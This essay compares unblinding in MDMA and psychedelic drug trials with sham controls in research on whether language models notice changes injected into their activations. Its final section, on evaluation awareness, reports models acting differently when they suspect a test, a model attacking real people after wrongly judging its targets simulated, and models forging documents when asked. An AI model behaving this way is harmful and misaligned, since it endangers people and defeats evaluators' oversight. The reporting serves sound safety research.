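Some researchers already ask participants early on to guess what they received. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, people guessed each day whether their capsule held a very small dose of a psychedelic or a placebo, and guessed again for each week. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants took a placebo and two small doses of LSD in separate sessions. They guessed 54% of the sessions correctly on the day and 64% at the end of the study, compared with 33% by chance. Being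 able to compare the sessions probably helped them.

Early guesses can show why patients guessed correctly, but they are less useful for measuring the resulting bias. Patients who feel MDMA strongly may both recognise it sooner and benefit more from it, so a link between early guesses and later improvement wouldn't prove that belief caused the improvement. Statistical corrections for unblinding also require outcome data from patients who received MDMA but believed it was placebo, and MAPP2 had only one such patient.

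In its letter, the FDA asks that any new trial record expectations at the start and guesses about treatment at the end, from therapists or raters as well as patients. It doesn't ask for guesses during the trial.

### Independent raters

The researchers who ran the MDMA trials took a lot of care to keep the assessors who scored patients blinded. In MAPP2, the assessors didn't know the study's design, the patient's treatment or how many sessions the patient had attended, and none of them interviewed the same patient twice. The researchers told patients not to reveal what they thought they had taken, and told assessors to avoid papers and talks about MDMA for PTSD.

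These precautions limit bias in the assessor's judgement. But the assessor can score only what the patient describes, so a patient who feels better or reports fewer symptoms because they believe they received MDMA will still get a better score. The assessors also could not prevent therapists from treating patients differently after watching them on MDMA for hours. Some of the FDA's advisers worried that therapists had influenced patients by suggestion.

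### Comparators that patients can feel

In 2016 the FDA suggested replacing the inactive placebo with something patients would notice, either niacin (a vitamin) or a low dose of MDMA. The applicant objected that niacin could make PTSD worse and that low doses of MDMA had made some patients anxious in earlier trials. In one trial, five patients on 25 milligrams had worse PTSD scores after treatment. In another, seven patients on 30 milligrams improved less than a group of eight on an inactive placebo in a separate trial.

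If low-dose MDMA harms patients, using it as the control makes the full dose look better than it is, the same problem as with the mineral oil in REDUCE-IT. Mitchell and colleagues gave this as a reason for preferring an inactive placebo, which they considered more conservative. An inactive placebo avoids bias from the comparator's own effects but not bias from unblinding, which could be larger. The evidence of harm is also weak, since it comes from a few patients and partly from comparing separate trials.

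A low dose could instead help patients, which would hide some of the full dose's benefit. A trial comparing full-dose MDMA, low-dose MDMA and an inactive placebo could show whether the low dose helps or harms patients, although their guesses about what they had received would complicate that comparison too.

People may still guess which treatment was given when the comparator has noticeable effects. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* describes a pain trial that used the sedative lorazepam as an active placebo because, like morphine, it causes sleepiness and dizziness. About two thirds of the participants still guessed correctly. *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* reports a trial in cancer patients that compared a high dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, with a very low one.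 On a 10-point scale, the staff who sat with the patients rated the high doses at 7.0 on average and the low doses at 1.7. In each group, only about one session in eight got a rating that would have fitted the other dose.

Researchers can also make patients less sure of what to expect. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose* told volunteers that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a stimulant, although the only possibilities were psilocybin and placebo. This may work for doses too small to notice, but patients would be unlikely to mistake a full dose of MDMA for ibuprofen.

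### Evidence on active placebos

If unblinding exaggerates drug effects, drugs should show a smaller advantage over active placebos than over ordinary ones. *Active placebos versus antidepressants for depression* (Moncrieff, Wessely and Hardy, 2004), a Cochrane review, found only a small advantage for antidepressants over active placebos. Excluding one unusually positive trial, the advantage was 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.34). This is consistent with unblinding inflating the results of trials that use ordinary placebos, but those trials may also have differed in their patients and methods.

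Trials that include both kinds of placebo give a fairer comparison. *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* (Laursen, Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2023), another Cochrane review, found 21 of them. Patients on active placebos reported results 0.08 standard deviations better, but the confidence interval ran from 0.20 better to 0.04 worse. In the five trials with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage was 0.24 and statistically significant, though these were not typical clinical trials. Even 0.24 is much less than the 0.7 in MAPP2, but subtracting one from the other would be risky because the active placebos may have convinced only some patients that they had received the drug.

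*Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (Laursen, Broager and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, compared separate trials of similar treatments. Its main analysis covered 727 trials and found that those with ordinary placebos exaggerated the benefit by 2% on average, though the true average could be anywhere from a 23% exaggeration to a 24% underestimate. Results varied widely between treatments, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Such an average is weak evidence about a drug as noticeable as MDMA.

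### Psychedelic trials since the refusal

*Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which had checked whether blinding worked. It also describes an attempt at a fairer comparison, between psychedelic trials in depression and antidepressant trials in which patients knew what they were taking. The two kinds of treatment did not differ significantly. This suggests knowing the treatment explains some of the apparent advantage of psychedelics, although the patients and the amount of care differed between the trials.

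The FDA will soon have to judge the same problem again. *NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Compass Pathways completed its application for psilocybin in treatment-resistant depression on 9 November 2026. The company says that its three main trials all succeeded and involved more than 1,000 people (Compass Pathways, 2026). Chance is unlikely to explain these results, but a larger trial doesn't reduce bias from patients knowing what they took.

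A second developer, Usona, has also applied. The FDA has reportedly shelved its fast-track voucher programme, so both developers may face longer reviews than they had hoped (*Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin*, Psychiatric Times, 2026). Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA's MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos* reports that the MDMA letter stayed private for a year, but that the FDA now says it will publish refusals promptly. If the FDA turns down psilocybin, other researchers should find out quickly whether unblinding was a reason.

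## Sham trials in tests of whether models notice changes to their own activations

Patients in the MDMA trials could usually tell that they had taken a drug. Some AI researchers are asking whether language models can similarly detect changes to their own activations. A model's report is weak evidence by itself, because models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, and can write similar descriptions whether or not anything inside them matches. Researchers therefore make the change themselves, so that they know the right answer. They compare the model's reports with those from sham trials, in which they leave the activations alone but keep everything else the same.

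### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words. The result is a steering vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and that they will do so in some trials.
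3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In an injection trial, add the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer. In a control trial, add nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept and wrote coherently. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it could have noticed that it was writing about bread, for example, for no reason and inferred that the thought had been injected.

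Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injection trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It never reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, and neither did the other released Claude models.

No false alarms in 100 trials doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

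f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 100 trials this gives about 3%, which is far below 20%, so occasional false alarms can't explain Opus 4.1's successes. The control trials were still worth running, because some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injected thoughts when there were none.

### Why an untouched control may be too weak

The control trials show that the injection caused the reports, but not how. Any disturbance might push a model towards answering yes. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and the share of yes answers didn't rise.

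The result was less reassuring when Lindsey asked a more closely related question, whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept.

Lindsey also injected random vectors. They had no effect at the usual strength, but when they were scaled up to the size of a concept vector injected at four times that strength, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. These nine reports are false alarms if the claim is that the model can read a concept in its activations, because a random vector is then a negative control, but they are correct if the claim is only that the model can detect a disturbance.

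In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tried to separate these claims by repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. It had no false alarms in 30 control trials. By the formula above, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, so it may not be detecting injections at the weakest layers.

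The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, it reported an injection almost as often, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to come from ordinary steering, in which a vector for bread makes a model talk about bread. Correct naming may be the easiest part of the results to explain without introspection, even though it sounds like the strongest evidence for it.

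Their control questions for a bias towards yes also resembled the real question more closely than Lindsey's did. With the same kind of introduction, they asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injected thought, whether it had gained the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself. At one of the better layers and a high strength, it answered yes to the question about hands in 29% of trials and to the one about the cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than that, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole effect at the better layers, though it could explain much of the effect elsewhere.

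### Changing the prompt instead of the activations

A model might also report an injection because its input seems odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this with a condition they call "gaslight". They left the activations unchanged but added an instruction to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to bring everything back to it, then asked about injected thoughts as usual.

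Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern: they gave very few false alarms in untouched trials and detected a fair number of injections. But both also frequently reported an injection when the researchers had changed only the prompt. This part of the test was a little unfair, because the only answers available were an injection or nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still mostly chose injection, Qwen mostly chose no intervention, and neither could reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

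The result undermines the claim that these models detect changes to their activations specifically. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they detect something unusual, because a model could notice something unusual without being able to tell what caused it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the usual experiment can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. They think that even a model that passed their harder test might be recognising a typical sign of injection, without representing its own state in any richer sense. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't modify them.

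### The case that some introspection survives

The best evidence against a simple bias towards answering yes comes from tracing what happens inside a model. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this mainly with Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected 500 concepts, and at their main setting the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials. In trials without an injection, it gave no false alarms with several versions of the prompt, but it gave some when the prompt described what an injection might be like or didn't mention injections.

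Macar and colleagues tested whether a model detects an injected vector only because the vector points in a direction that makes the model say yes. If so, reversing the vector should make the model say no. They took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

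They then found a likely mechanism. One set of features in the later layers promotes the answer "no" by default. A much larger set in earlier layers responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the "no" features. When the researchers held 200 of the "no" features at their normal values during an injection, reports of a thought fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the values from an injection trial into a trial with no injection raised reports from zero to as much as 25%.

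Training seems to hide some of a model's ability to notice changes to its activations. Removing the direction in the activations that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection of weaker injections from 11% to 64%, and false alarms from 0% to 7%. If the removal had only made Gemma more likely to say yes, both rates would have risen by similar amounts.

So this model, at least, has an internal route from the disturbance to the report. But Singh and colleagues' results would also lead us to expect a system that responds to many kinds of disturbance. To test whether odd text and altered activations take the same route, one could run their gaslight prompts through Gemma and check whether the same "no" features switch off.

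### Masked introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) combined several controls in one design. It tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model received a question from an ordinary benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem, while the researcher altered its activations, and then had to say whether its computation had changed. Most of the alterations, such as scaling or blanking out part of the activations, didn't represent a concept.

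| Comparison | What happens | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paired sham | The same model gets the same question with nothing altered | The model says the same thing whatever happens |
| Impact-matched random perturbation | A random change shifts the model's next-token probabilities as much as the intended one | The model notices disruption in general |
| Outside observer | An unaltered copy of the model sees only the visible text | Anyone could tell from the text |
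| Model trained to succeed | Fine-tuning teaches a copy to report changes | The test can't register a correct report |
| Probe on the activations | A simple classifier looks for the change | The change leaves nothing to report |

The first three comparisons show what a success would mean, and the last two show what a failure would mean.

To score the answers, Ferrara used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from research on human perception:

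d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A model that always answers yes has a perfect hit rate, but its d′ is 0 because its false alarm rate is equally high.

The trained model correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams. The formula breaks down at exactly 0% and 100%, so the usual correction moves each rate by half a trial, to 99.5% and 0.5%. Then

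d′ = 2.576 − (−2.576) = 5.15

A score of 5.15 is the highest possible with 100 trials of each kind. A perfect record over 1,000 trials of each kind would give 6.58, so the score partly reflects the number of trials.

For comparison, Opus 4.1's 20% hit rate gives a d′ of about 1.7 if its false alarm rate was 0.5%, and about 1.0 if it was 3%. Both d′ values are probably too low, because Lindsey counted a detection as a hit only if the model also named the concept.

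### What the masked design found

None of the eight models reliably distinguished altered runs from shams. Across all of them, d′ was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.04). Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 89% of shams.

Each model had only 10 to 94 usable pairs, because there were two questions from each of 12 benchmarks and many answers were unreadable. Mistral's apparent modest sensitivity, a d′ of 0.37 over 74 pairs, largely disappeared in a larger experiment, where its d′ was 0.02 over 3,646 pairs. That experiment covered only Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, and it found no useful sensitivity. Their combined d′ was 0.004 over 11,216 usable pairs, or −0.12 when unreadable answers were counted as failures to detect anything.

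The random perturbation was properly matched to the intended one for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral, the random change disrupted the output about 40% more than the intended one. For the other six, Ferrara fixed only the length of the random vector, and the steering experiments showed that this doesn't equalise its effect. Several of those six models reported a change more often after the random perturbation than after the intended one. Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of random trials and 30% of intended ones. Disturbance therefore does seem to trigger some reports, and a stronger intended change might have produced more of them.

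The outside observer was also a weaker control than it sounds. In the main experiment, the researcher asked about the change before the model had written anything, so the observer received only the benchmark question.

The results from the probe and the trained model make it hard to blame the failure on the test. At the layer where the change occurred, the probe identified altered runs with 96% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral. In deeper layers, it made no errors on 48 held-out examples. The activations therefore contained information about the change that the models didn't use in their answers. The success of the trained model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, shows that the scoring works and that a model of this size can learn to report at least one kind of change. It was trained on that same kind, in which a random direction replaced the activations at the first three tokens, so its success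 doesn't show that the other changes were equally easy to notice.

Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence carried some information, averaging 62% in altered runs and 86% in shams. Altering the activations may lower the model's stated confidence in any answer, whatever the question. Measuring its confidence in answers to unrelated questions would help to test this.

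These results don't contradict Lindsey's. The models were probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, and the changes were of a different kind. Ferrara also required answers in a rigid, computer-readable format, and Macar and colleagues found that a fixed format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in the larger Qwen3-235B. The experiments suggest that some large models can sometimes detect that something is unusual, but there is much less evidence that they can identify what it is or where it came from.

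### Running the same subject twice

A patient can't take both the drug and the placebo on the same day in the same state. Researchers can give them in turn, but by the second treatment the illness may have changed, the first treatment may still be working, and the patient remembers the first treatment, so most trials compare groups of different people.

With a model, researchers can have both. Ferrara ran each question once with the change and once without, using the same parameters and prompt. The model had no memory of the other run and always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between the answers came from the change or from tiny variations in the computer's arithmetic. Lindsey instead let the model choose tokens partly at random. A single pair of runs then proves little, but researchers can repeat both conditions as many times as they need and compare how often each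 answer appears.

Researchers can also restart a run from the middle. Macar and colleagues relied on this in their experiment with the "no" features, where they copied internal values from one run into another and left everything else unchanged. A clinical trial cannot take one effect of a drug and produce it in the same patient without the drug.

More runs don't make the sample more varied, however. Qwen2.5-7B's 7,570 pairs in the larger experiment came from 384 benchmark questions.

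### Evaluation awareness as lost blinding

In a safety test, researchers usually want the model *not* to notice the test, because a model that recognises it is no longer blind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That is close to the 94% of MDMA patients who guessed their treatment correctly, but considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. The 96% is also only a hit rate. If Mythos 5.2 raised the same possibility in 96% of real conversations, d′ would be 0, meaning that its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real use.

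A model might recognise every test and still behave no differently. In automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs in the model's activations that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

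It isn't obvious whether a model that reasons more about being tested is more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the parameters of three open models to make them reason more or less about being tested, then gave the models harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a named university.

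| Model | Less test-aware | Unedited | More test-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 20% | 22% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 12% | 28% |

The figures show how often each model carried out the task. Qwen3 behaved much worse when it was less aware of tests, which is what evaluators fear. The other two behaved slightly better, perhaps because a model that suspects a test may also conclude that nobody will get hurt. The main results don't include a random edit of the same size, so some of these changes could come from disturbing the model rather than from lowering its test awareness. Attempts to suppress evaluation awareness by steering have the same problem.

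A model can also be wrong about being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves more doubt when the model suspects a test.

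Drug researchers sometimes use an active placebo to deal with lost blinding, but there is no established equivalent for evaluation awareness. It would have to make a model equally suspicious in tests and in real use without otherwise changing its behaviour. Adding signs of a test to real work might equalise suspicion, but it would probably change behaviour in other ways too. Abdelnabi and Salem's unedited QwQ forged documents or did something similar in 70% of tasks that named an invented organisation, such as "Test University", and in 36% of tasks that named a real one. The invented name may have made the model suspect a test, but it also made the request less harmful. Evaluators would also struggle to check that suspicion was equal, because a model can stop mentioning tests in its reasoning and still recognise them.
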